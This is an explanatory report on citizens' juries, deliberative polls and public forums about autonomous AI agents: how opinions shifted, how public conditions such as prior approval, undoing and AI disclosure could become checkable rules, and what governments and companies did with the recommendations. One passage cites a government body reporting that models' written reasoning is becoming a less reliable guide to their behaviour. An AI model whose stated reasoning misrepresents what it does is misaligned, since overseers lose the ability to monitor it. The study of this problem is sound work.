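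Fishkin's design is meant to prevent this by assigning people to groups at random, but random groups are balanced only when the population is evenly divided. With 54.7% of Americans against the autonomous glasses and 18.2% in favour, a typical group of ten would have started with five or six opponents and about two supporters.

The Indian results are harder to explain this way. A typical Indian group of ten would have started with about five supporters of the autonomous glasses and three opponents, yet opinion moved towards the opponents. Pressure from the majority can't explain that shift. The average Indian rating changed significantly on nine proposals, but it moved further in the direction it already leaned on only four. Americans and Indians began on opposite sides over the glasses and both moved towards opposing them, which suggests that the arguments against autonomous recording were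 more persuasive, or that the briefing made them seem so.

Deliberative polls have another protection that citizens' juries lack, because participants fill in their final questionnaires individually and do not have to agree. Jurors have to write recommendations together, so a member who disagrees has to hold out against people she has spent days with. Group polarisation is therefore a greater worry for a jury's verdict than for a poll's percentages. Organisers could measure it by having each juror answer privately before the discussion, after the evidence and after the vote.

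### Will the new views last?

A year after America in One Room, the participants had mostly returned to their earlier policy views and feelings about the other party, according to PolicyEd, an educational site run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. Their interest in politics lasted longer. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year later. The published results of the glasses forum include no later survey, so they don't show whether participants kept the views they expressed in November 2025.

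How much this matters depends on what the commissioning body wants to know. A company trying to predict whether customers will accept autonomous glasses should worry, because most customers won't have attended a forum, and those who did may have returned to their earlier views. A government that wants advice from informed people has less reason to worry, because participants were informed when they gave their advice, even if they later forget what they learned.

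Views can also go out of date because the technology changes. The 2023 forum was about chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) points out that by the 2024 forum, people had begun using AI agents, as well as tools that generate images, audio and video. Hewitt and colleagues left some political topics out of their experiment because the facts had changed since the original polls, and they expect AI questions to need new polls soon as well.

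The glasses forum repeated its questions for a future, ten years away, in which many people wear AI glasses. The answers differed little from those about the present. After the discussions, 71.2% of American participants opposed autonomous recording in that future, compared with 72.7% for the present. Among Indian participants, the figures were 45.6% and 51.8%. Many participants expected the technology to handle autonomy better by then.

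As the technology improves, some objections will probably last longer than others. People who worried that the glasses would leak sensitive recordings might accept a system with a long record of keeping data safe. Improvements would do less to satisfy people who object to glasses filming strangers without their consent, since more capable glasses would still do that.

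## Can the conditions be turned into rules that can be checked?

Most of the public's conditions could become rules that an inspector can check, but the easiest version to check often falls short of what people asked for. For example, a log can show that someone clicked "approve" before an AI agent made a payment, but not that they read what they were approving. A regulator has to decide what each rule requires and what counts as evidence that a company has followed it. The table gives one possible rule and form of evidence for each of six recurring conditions.

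| Condition | What the rule must specify | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Which actions need it and what the person must see first | Share of planted mistakes that people refuse to approve |
| Ability to undo | Which actions, for how long and at whose cost | Share of test actions that inspectors can reverse in time |
| Explanation | Who receives it and what it must help them do | Decisions change when the stated reason changes |
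| Notice of AI | Who must be told, and at what point | Test calls and messages |
| Independent testing | Who may test, the pass mark and when to retest | All test results, including failures |
| Someone who answers for harm | Who pays first and by when | Time from complaint to compensation |

### The cost of approval

Suppose an AI agent takes 200 steps a day, such as opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. If its user spends 20 seconds reading and approving each step, the total is 67 minutes:

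200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes

If the user approves only the 5% of steps that nobody can undo, the total falls to just over three minutes:

10 × 20 seconds = 200 seconds ≈ 3.3 minutes

Asking for approval too often also makes each approval a less reliable check. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one step in 200 is a mistake. Reading every prompt takes over an hour a day to find one error, while clicking after two seconds takes less than seven minutes in total. Clicking without reading is nearly always harmless, so users learn that reading is unnecessary. If the agent improves to one mistake in 2,000 steps, users will go ten days on average between mistakes and will probably be even less attentive.

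Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how much autonomy people give Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. The agent asks the user to approve each action unless they change the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

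Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many of these interruptions were meant to get the work done, and they don't show how many harmful steps users missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. In addition, programmers can test code before releasing it, while someone whose agent sends money to the wrong person may find out only afterwards.

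Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. The conclusion is also compatible with the public's condition, since most respondents in the Global Dialogues wanted to be asked in high-stakes settings, which is far less often than at every step. When Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the user in the example would be asked to approve fewer than two irreversible actions a day.

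The rule could list the actions that need approval, such as payments above a set amount, messages to strangers, permanent deletions and orders for medicine. A regulator shouldn't leave the agent to decide which steps are irreversible. If it failed to recognise one in ten, a user with ten such steps a day would face one miss a day on average. Inspectors could give the agent test tasks that include the listed actions and count how often it stops to ask.

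### Does the person notice mistakes?

Testing the software does not show whether the person approving its actions does that job well. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that governments have mostly assumed that people can. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Overseers often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and explanations can make them trust its mistakes more. Green has also pointed out that overseers often "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

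In Green's view, ineffective oversight can be worse than none because it gives false assurance. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects five in every 100 claims for a benefit, and the officials who review its decisions catch one of the five. The agency still makes four wrong decisions, but it can now say that humans oversee the system and blame the officials who approved them. Without the officials, it might have had to fix the algorithm before using it.

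*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says that American policymakers are quickly making a human in the loop their default safeguard for AI in government. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and then have the public review and approve its case.

Regulators can ask companies for the same kind of evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking. A checklist covers whether the overseer has had training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much and has a stop button. It is easy to use, but a company could satisfy every item with an overseer who never notices an error. An empirical test measures whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time notice its errors,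 intervene when necessary and correctly overrule it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by using a test when the checklist gives an unclear result.

A realistic test of overseers can take a long time. Suppose an inspector plants 50 mistakes among 10,000 actions, or one in 200, and overseers catch 40 of them. Their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. At 20 seconds per action, the test takes about 56 hours. If the inspector planted the same 50 mistakes in every tenth action, it would take under three hours, but people who find an error every few minutes will be more alert than on a normal working day. A company could get a better estimate by planting harmless mistakes in everyday use over several months.

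Some failures are difficult to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so testers may not agree on which hiring decisions were wrong. Results from one setting may not apply to another, because monitoring a vehicle takes hours of sustained attention, while reviewing job applications takes moral judgment. Small businesses may not have the money or expertise for such tests. But if the rules include no concrete standard, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

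### Undoing an action

A rule on undoing an agent's actions has to distinguish between reversing an action and compensating for it. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, the airline might restore the booking, or it might have already sold the seat and be able to offer only money. The rule should state how long users have to reverse each kind of action and who pays any difference. Inspectors could make 100 test purchases, cancel them before the deadline and count how many refunds arrive in full.

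Two reversible steps can have an irreversible result. An agent can safely overwrite a file while a backup exists, or delete the backup while the original exists, but doing both destroys the file. Anthropic analysed its customers' agents one action at a time and couldn't reconstruct whole sequences, so its figure of 0.8% may miss cases like this. The company's AI also classified the actions without staff inspecting the underlying data. Inspectors would need to test complete tasks as well as single steps.

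Regulators could also reduce how many approvals people must give by making more actions reversible. Suppose a bank waits an hour before sending any payment an agent makes, and tells the customer, who can cancel it. The agent can then act and report (step three on the ladder of autonomy) without waiting for approval. This arrangement would suit a phone bill better than an urgent payment, and would protect only customers who see the message in time.

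### Reasons and notice

What an explanation should contain depends on who needs it. An applicant rejected by a hiring system needs reasons she can act on, while the employee overseeing the system needs to know when to distrust it. Inspectors could check the reasons given to applicants without examining how the system works. If an employer tells an applicant that she was rejected because she had no forklift licence, inspectors can resubmit her application with only the licence added. If the system still rejects her, the reason was false or incomplete. Repeating this for several hundred applicants would show how often the employer's explanations are wrong.

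Some AI models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to the models' behaviour.

The easiest condition to check is that people are told when they are interacting with AI, and EU law already requires this for certain systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists it among the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers transparency and took effect on 2 August 2026. To make the duty precise, a regulator has to say when the disclosure must come. For example, an agent that phones a restaurant could identify itself in its first sentence, or only if the employee asks.

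Researchers can already test the weaker rule, which requires AI systems to disclose what they are when people ask. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which measures this in five languages and in both text and speech. But participants in the forum on AI agents wanted to know when they are dealing with one, and a restaurant employee who doesn't suspect that a caller is an AI won't ask. Inspectors could test the stronger rule by having agents call a phone number the inspectors control and counting how many identify themselves without being asked.

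### Outside tests and someone to answer for harm

An independent test needs a pass mark. Britain's law on driverless vehicles uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for an agent that manages someone's bills. A regulator could give the agent and a competent bookkeeper the same invoices, then compare how many late, missed and mistaken payments each makes.

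The rule must also stop companies from shopping around. Suppose a poor system has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test. If the company hires five testers and publishes only the best result, the chance that it can show a pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Requiring companies to register each test before it begins would prevent this. Companies would also need to retest after major updates, because a result for one version may not apply to the next.

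The EU has begun to sort outside assessors by the technology they can examine, using codes set out in a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act (published on EUR-Lex). "Agentic AI" shares a code with all other emerging technologies that have no code of their own, so the code alone doesn't show that an assessor has experience with agents.

When harm occurs, it is often hard to find out who caused it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders food without accounting for the customer's wheat or soy allergy. The customer's instructions may have been unclear, the agent may have failed to pass them on, the language model may have left the allergy out of its summary, or a restaurant worker may have failed to check the order. The paper proposes that agents record each decision and the reasons for it, because otherwise nobody could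 assign responsibility.

Records eventually help to establish the cause, but a customer in hospital shouldn't have to investigate four possibilities before getting any money. A regulator could require the company that provides the agent to pay first and then recover the cost from whoever was at fault. That would fit the view of most respondents in the Global Dialogues, who held AI companies primarily accountable.

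Naming an individual is riskier, because the overseer may take the blame for a system they had no real power to control. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says overseers need "AI literacy, training and authority". It adds that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person followed the instructions for overseeing it. An inspector could check an overseer's authority by looking at how often the overseer has overruled the system and whether those decisions stood.

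### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act turns some of the public's conditions into law for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

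Article 14 comes close to the Belgian panel's demand that people be involved throughout a decision, but it doesn't generally require approval before the system acts. On its own, it wouldn't stop an employer from letting a hiring system send out rejections while someone monitors it and can step in. The closest it comes to requiring prior approval is a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to someone's arrest.

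The right to reverse an output is also weaker than the ability to undo its effects. An employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection, but that won't help much if someone else has already started the job. Article 14 is also about the overseer's understanding, so a rejected applicant would have to look elsewhere in the law for an explanation. But it does require a stop button or similar procedure, which the published results of the forums on agents don't mention.

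The article addresses careless approval by requiring that overseers can "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on AI. Awareness is easy to document with a training certificate, but people who know about the tendency can still give in to it. Testing whether overseers catch planted mistakes would be much better evidence that the oversight works.

Companies don't have to comply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the July 2026 law postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November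 2027 and keep using it without the protections of Article 14, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it. An agent that books its owner's holidays is outside the high-risk areas.

### Earning autonomy in stages

Article 14 requires more oversight of more autonomous systems, but it doesn't set out how a system could earn more autonomy. Cheng and colleagues, who include the associate director of the Stanford lab that ran the forum on AI agents, propose four stages:

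1. **Assisted agents** make recommendations, and people decide.
2. **Collaborative agents** share decisions and work with people.
3. **Agents with supervised autonomy** act alone within limits, and people review what they do.
4. **Fully autonomous agents** act alone, while people set policy and can audit them.

An agent would gain more autonomy only after measurements showed that it was reliable. A human authority would have to explicitly approve and document each increase, and people would continue to make spot checks. A person would review large payments and clinical recommendations, and the system would suspend an agent that behaved abnormally and hand control to a person. Cheng and colleagues base the idea on driver-assistance systems, which at first required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later systems let drivers briefly give up control but still required them to watch the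 road and be ready to take over.

The proposal would require approval before action only temporarily, and it is unclear whether the forum's participants intended that. It also lets companies and users decide how much autonomy to grant. To enforce the proposal, a regulator would need a threshold, such as fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 irreversible steps. As with crash-free miles, an agent would need to complete about 3,000 such steps in a row without a serious mistake to provide good evidence that it meets the threshold. At ten irreversible steps a day, that would take one user's agent 300 days.

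A company could combine the records of 1,000 users and reach 3,000 steps in less than a day. But nearly all of those steps might be routine bill payments, and an agent that pays bills perfectly could still get someone's taxes wrong. The company would need a separate record for each kind of task, and new records whenever it replaced the underlying model.

The evidence also depends on the people whose oversight the company wants to reduce. If the agent's record counts every approved step as correct, users who approve steps without reading them will make the agent look more reliable than it is, and the company might then give it more autonomy. Independent checks on a random sample of completed steps would be a sounder basis for that decision.

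### A label for public-sector tools

In 2025 Nesta, a British research foundation, tried to turn public judgments into guidance officials could use when choosing AI tools. It held 36 deliberative workshops with 281 people, including users of social care. The workshops covered two tools, Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes, and Magic Notes, which reduces social workers' paperwork. Nesta then produced an "AI Social Readiness Advisory Label" for each tool, with recommended safeguards and ratings of public confidence.

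Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes the assessment of Consult. In May and June 2025, 144 people attended one of 18 sessions, each lasting three and a half hours. They watched videos about AI and Consult, discussed the tool's benefits and risks, and answered questions individually. By the end, 60% felt positive about using Consult in public services and 71% valued its benefits, but 42% were comfortable with the risks and 34% were not. The label shows all three results, which makes it harder for an official to mistake general approval for satisfaction with the safeguards.

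When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% of participants included human oversight. The label turns this into a condition that officials can check. Consult needs a new assessment if its developers remove the step in which people verify and approve the themes, or let it make recommendations that affect how officials interpret the responses. Changes that make it less accurate or easier to manipulate would also require one.

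The label is less precise about how many responses officials should read themselves. Participants thought that this should depend on how sensitive the topic is. A regulator could turn that into numbers by deciding what rate of error officials must be able to detect. If Consult puts 2% of responses under the wrong theme, an official who checks 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes:

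1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The official would need to check about 600 to have the same chance when the error rate is 0.5%. These numbers are almost the same for a consultation with 10,000 responses as for one with 100,000, so a fixed-percentage rule would require too few checks in small consultations or too many in large ones.

The tools' developers had some influence over the process. An independent expert assessed Consult, but relied on information from the government team that built it. That team also reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance, and both tools' developers had someone on Nesta's advisory group. Participants still criticised Consult. Even after hearing how the team planned to address the risk, more than three-quarters were concerned that people could manipulate the AI model, and many groups disliked Consult's reliance on a model from an American company.

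Both developers accepted all the recommendations, but the label is only advice, so a department can use Consult without following it. Participants were often surprised to learn that the safeguards weren't compulsory. One said of the guidelines on using AI, "I want them to be mandatory," and asked for "real repercussions".

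## What happened to the recommendations?

No mini-public has yet clearly produced a binding rule on autonomous AI. The Irish government responded to its health jury and later adopted a strategy with the same central principle, but officials already held that view. Colorado replaced its AI law a few months after a deliberative poll about it, but the new law came mainly from private negotiations between interest groups. Meta and Anthropic can each point to a small product change that began with public input.

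Recommendations can lead to no answer, a public response, a change in a product or policy, or a legal duty. A public response requires little, since a minister can thank a jury and then go ahead with her existing plans. A new policy matters more, but whoever adopted it can usually drop it. A legal duty binds even people who disagree with it, although lawmakers can repeal it, as Colorado's lawmakers did with their 2024 law before it took effect.

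### Ireland's health jury

After finishing their work, the Irish jurors wrote an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise. They asked for a regulator and a national strategy for AI in health care over the next five years, according to RTÉ. In a written answer in April 2025, the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, told parliament that the jury's recommendations would "help inform" a strategy her department had begun to write. She did not accept or reject any of the 25 recommendations individually, and described the jury's organiser, IPPOSI, as one of a wide range of groups the department was consulting.

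The government launched the strategy, AI for Care, in March 2026. One of its six principles is "Human in the Loop", under which AI supports health professionals and does not replace them, according to *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026) from the HSE, Ireland's public health service. This principle is very close to the jury's central belief. At the launch, Carroll MacNeill also stressed mandatory human oversight, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*.

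That announcement credits "patients and other stakeholders" but does not mention the jury. Neither does the minister's statement to parliament a week later (Oireachtas, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2026). The clearest claim of influence is in *Strategy meets reality* (Ward, 2026), which says the jury's recommendations underlie the strategy. Ward is a partner at the consulting firm EY and was not speaking for the government.

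The strategy might have looked much the same without the jury. The government had already promised a strategy in its programme for office, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk medical AI, had become law a month before the jury first met. Richard Greene, the health service's chief clinical information officer, sat on the jury's oversight panel and later spoke in support of the strategy. He may have taken the jurors' ideas back to the health service, or he may already have agreed with them.

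A simple calculation shows why agreement makes influence so hard to detect. Suppose an observer starts out evenly unsure whether a jury influenced a government, and assumes that a government under its influence would certainly adopt its proposal. If officials had a 90% chance of adopting the proposal anyway, seeing them adopt it barely changes the observer's estimate:

chance that the jury had influence = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

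If officials had only a 10% chance of adopting it without the jury, the estimate rises much further:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

The jury's more unusual proposals are therefore a better test. The main one was for an independent regulator of AI in health care, and the government has not adopted it. Ireland instead divided the regulation of AI among 15 authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). A new AI Office coordinates them, and the government appointed its board in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

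The 15 authorities include the health products regulator and the HSE, according to Beauchamps, an Irish law firm. The HSE runs services that use AI, so it is not the independent regulator the jurors had in mind.

The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, the legal basis for the new system, has become law, according to the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. HIQA, which sets standards for Irish health services, says the bill is meant to apply the EU's AI Act "without adding national requirements". That left little room for a jury to add a duty of its own. HIQA's guidance on using AI safely covers accountability and openness with patients, but its stated purpose is to promote awareness and good practice.

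Officials could make a jury's influence much easier to judge by publishing their own position before it meets. Afterwards, they could respond to each recommendation separately and give their reasons for rejecting any.

### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, reluctantly signed the state's 2024 AI law, and legislators later postponed it to June 2026. In October 2025, the month of the Stanford lab's deliberative poll on the law, Polis convened a working group to end the dispute over it. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), the group met in private, with business and technology groups often opposing civil rights and labour groups.

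The group agreed on a replacement in March 2026. Under its plan, an organisation that used AI in a decision against someone would have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person could correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Some companies and educational institutions had warned that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff's time. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and an organisation would have 90 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

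Polis called the agreement unanimous. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said there were "many caveats" to the members' yes votes, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

Senators introduced the bill on 1 May, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law keeps the duty to tell people when they are dealing with automated decision-making technology, the right to correct data and the right to request a human review. Until 2030, organisations get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, a month less than the working group proposed.

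Colorado legislators dropped the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). They also dropped its requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). If a landlord's system confuses a woman with an evicted tenant, she can still get her record corrected. But the landlord won't have to assess beforehand whether the system tends to reject some groups unfairly, and she is unlikely to discover such a pattern from her own case.

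The poll may have influenced some of the people involved, but the official records show no sign of this. The legislature's summary of the law does not mention the poll. The Colorado General Assembly's record of the main Senate hearing, *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), lists 23 witnesses, including the working group's facilitator. All but two represented organisations, and none represented the Stanford lab. Other people submitted written testimony, and members of the working group could have read the poll's results privately.

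The new law has more obvious explanations. The bill put many of the working group's recommendations into law, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House passes bill to establish Colorado’s regulatory framework on automated decision-making technology*. Goodwin attributes the change to fears of overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws. The firm also mentions the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act, but that came in May 2026, seven months after the working group started.

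The rights that survived aren't good evidence of the poll's influence either, because the 2024 law already included them. They also match the priorities of Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and main sponsor of both laws, who told KUNC that people should have access to the decision and an opportunity to correct it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that, after Polis signed the replacement, Rodriguez called the 2024 version "pretty aggressive". The evidence would be stronger if the working group had planned to drop a right and then kept it after seeing that most participants wanted it.

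Coloradans don't have these protections yet. The 2024 law never took effect, and the new duties start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Businesses are still contesting the details. The attorney general's department published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise isn't binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It wants the rules to apply no earlier than a year after the department publishes the final version, or else to include a grace period or staged deadlines. Its members can keep pressing their case at each stage,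 but the 254 participants in the deliberative poll have no organisation to do this for them.

### What companies changed

The product change that Meta highlights is its decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build public spaces on its Horizon platform. Meta says "a direct role" in that decision was played by a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, which involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. The forum was about how people treat one another, so it's a weak guide to whether Meta will adopt the conditions the public sets for AI agents.

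Meta says its later forums on AI also inform its products and policies, but that this can take time and affect many decisions. That is plausible, since a company may need years to redesign a product, but it makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Meta could make checking easier by listing what participants asked for, such as being able to see and delete a chatbot's memory of them, and stating which of its products already allowed this before the forum.

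Companies' responses to the forum on AI agents were even less specific. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. She publicly presented these views as support for what Cohere was already doing. A stronger response would name a payment or medical task for which Cohere has started requiring approval.

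OpenAI's 2023 grants paid for experiments in collecting public views and did not commit the company to using the results. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, but that the work never came close to the scale the company could have supported.

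In 2023, Anthropic trained a research model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. This changed a commercial product, but the change was small compared with the 75 principles that the public process produced.

According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote Anthropic's next constitution, published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts but not from Claude's many users.

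In 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. People who avoid Claude had no chance to answer. Knowing what users hope to do with Claude also doesn't settle how it should behave when two of them want different things.

Landemore thinks Anthropic has shown that public input works and lacks only the will to use it. There may also be practical obstacles, because the public's principles sometimes conflict and someone has to settle those conflicts before an agent gets access to a person's email and bank account. A citizens' jury could discuss these conflicts and propose rules, but this would be worthwhile only if Anthropic gave up some control over the text.

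### Recommendations with and without a decision to influence

The British workshops on driverless vehicles have probably come closest to shaping a legal rule, because the government's draft safety principles reflect how participants described good driving. But Parliament had already chosen the overall standard, and organisations answering the call for evidence had described good driving in similar terms, so the workshops weren't the only source of the idea.

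Nesta's workshops had a more immediate effect, because the developers of both public-sector tools accepted the recommendations, although these are only advice.

In both cases, the people receiving the recommendations controlled the rule or product in question. The Swiss assembly, the Belgian panel and the People's Panel on AI were in a weaker position. A university organised the Swiss assembly and could not commit the federal government to anything. The Belgian panel had government backing, but EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met. The People's Panel wanted a global governing body, which no single government can create. A formal reply to these groups might have changed little, because a minister can welcome a proposal without having the power to carry it out.

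### Calls for official assemblies

In December 2025, the Irish parliament's committee on AI made 85 recommendations, including one for a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The chair, Malcolm Byrne, said the committee would publish further interim reports and a final one, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

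The committee also wanted the national AI Office running by August 2026, and the government appointed the office's board that month. The office was part of Ireland's plan for applying the EU's AI Act, so the appointments don't necessarily show that the committee is influential. The proposal for an assembly is a better test of its influence because EU law does not require one.

A group in Edinburgh made a similar request to the British government in 2026, asking for a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. They met for one day as a "stakeholder assembly" and, unlike the members of a mini-public, were not a random sample of the population. Their support is therefore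 evidence that people involved in AI policy like the idea, but not that the public does.

Neither group can convene an assembly itself. Landemore argues that national assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. The commitment matters because members then know who has to answer them and how. When Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss reported in 2023, the government promised to respond comprehensively to all its recommendations after a parliamentary committee had considered them (Oireachtas, 2023).

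Official backing has sometimes led to major changes. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion recommended removing the constitutional ban, but the change needed voters' approval, and about two-thirds voted for it in a 2018 referendum.

President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that their proposals would go forward "without filter", but the climate law of 2021 left out some and weakened others. The promise wasn't binding, but it was public, so members could hold it against the government when it fell short.

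## By what right could a randomly chosen panel set rules for everyone?

A randomly chosen panel has the best claim to set binding rules when an elected parliament gives it a limited mandate that parliament can withdraw. Being selected by lottery and studying for a few weekends doesn't give 100 people a right to bind everyone else, and a government's promise to follow their recommendations doesn't show that they deserve that power. Lawmakers still have good reason to listen to the panel, because its members have heard the evidence and don't face re-election.

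### The argument for binding power

The case has three premises:

1. People affected by a rule should have a say in it.
2. A random sample can stand in for all of them.
3. Information and discussion improve the sample's judgment.

Therefore the sample's conclusions should bind everyone.

James Fishkin's argument relies on what the public would think if it were informed. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces the idea through his books, which describe the result of a deliberative poll as the public's "considered judgement". Fishkin argues that we can learn what the public would think only by starting with a sample that resembles it in demographics and attitudes.

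In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that large assemblies of citizens chosen by lot should be able to set the agenda and make laws, while staying open to ideas from everyone else. She thinks a diverse group can often solve political problems better than a group of more able people who all think alike.

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation if she understood it, but still has to ask her. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the considered judgement in a deliberative poll is similarly hypothetical, since most of the public never made it. Because the poll uses a fixed list of proposals, it also can't show whether an informed public would have preferred something else.

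### Standing in for people who weren't there

Suppose a panel of 100 votes 65 to 35 to stop chatbots from trying to change their users' political opinions. Nobody elected the panel's members, and voters can't remove them for supporting the ban, as they could a member of parliament.

Supporters of sortition see an advantage in this system because panel members who never face re-election don't need donors or party leaders. However, the public also has no way to punish a member who was careless or took a bribe. Many judges are unelected too, but they have to apply existing law and explain their decisions, which higher courts can overturn. A panel with binding power would need comparable checks.

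Random selection can also leave people out. If one person in 100 depends on a chatbot because of a disability, a random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance of including no such person. Balancing the lottery by age and region doesn't solve this, and the missing trait may be the one that matters most. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people considered a panel more legitimate if they saw its members as "people like me". But Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, notes that respondents in one such study cared whether members were like them on the issue at stake, and also wanted the panel to include people from the opposing camp.

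### Expertise and authority

Critics also object that AI is too complex for a panel of non-experts. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) agree that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with help from experts.

The persuasion ban involves both kinds of question. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot changes people's minds, but that doesn't settle how much political influence a company should have. Panel members could still make poor value judgments because they misunderstand the facts. For example, if they believed chatbots persuade nearly everyone who uses them, they might accept a much harsher rule than the evidence supports.

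The American philosopher David Estlund gives a more basic answer in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Your doctor may know what you should eat, but you can still ignore her advice. People also reasonably disagree about who the experts are. For example, an AI company's chief scientist and one of its academic critics might each consider the other unqualified to set safety rules.

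Estlund's answer also weakens the case for panels. If knowing more doesn't entitle scientists to rule, it doesn't entitle 100 people who have spent 60 hours listening to scientists. Supporters of panels must then rely on the fairness of the lottery, in which everyone has the same chance of selection. That is a form of equality, but once the organisers draw the names, only the 100 people selected have power over the rule.

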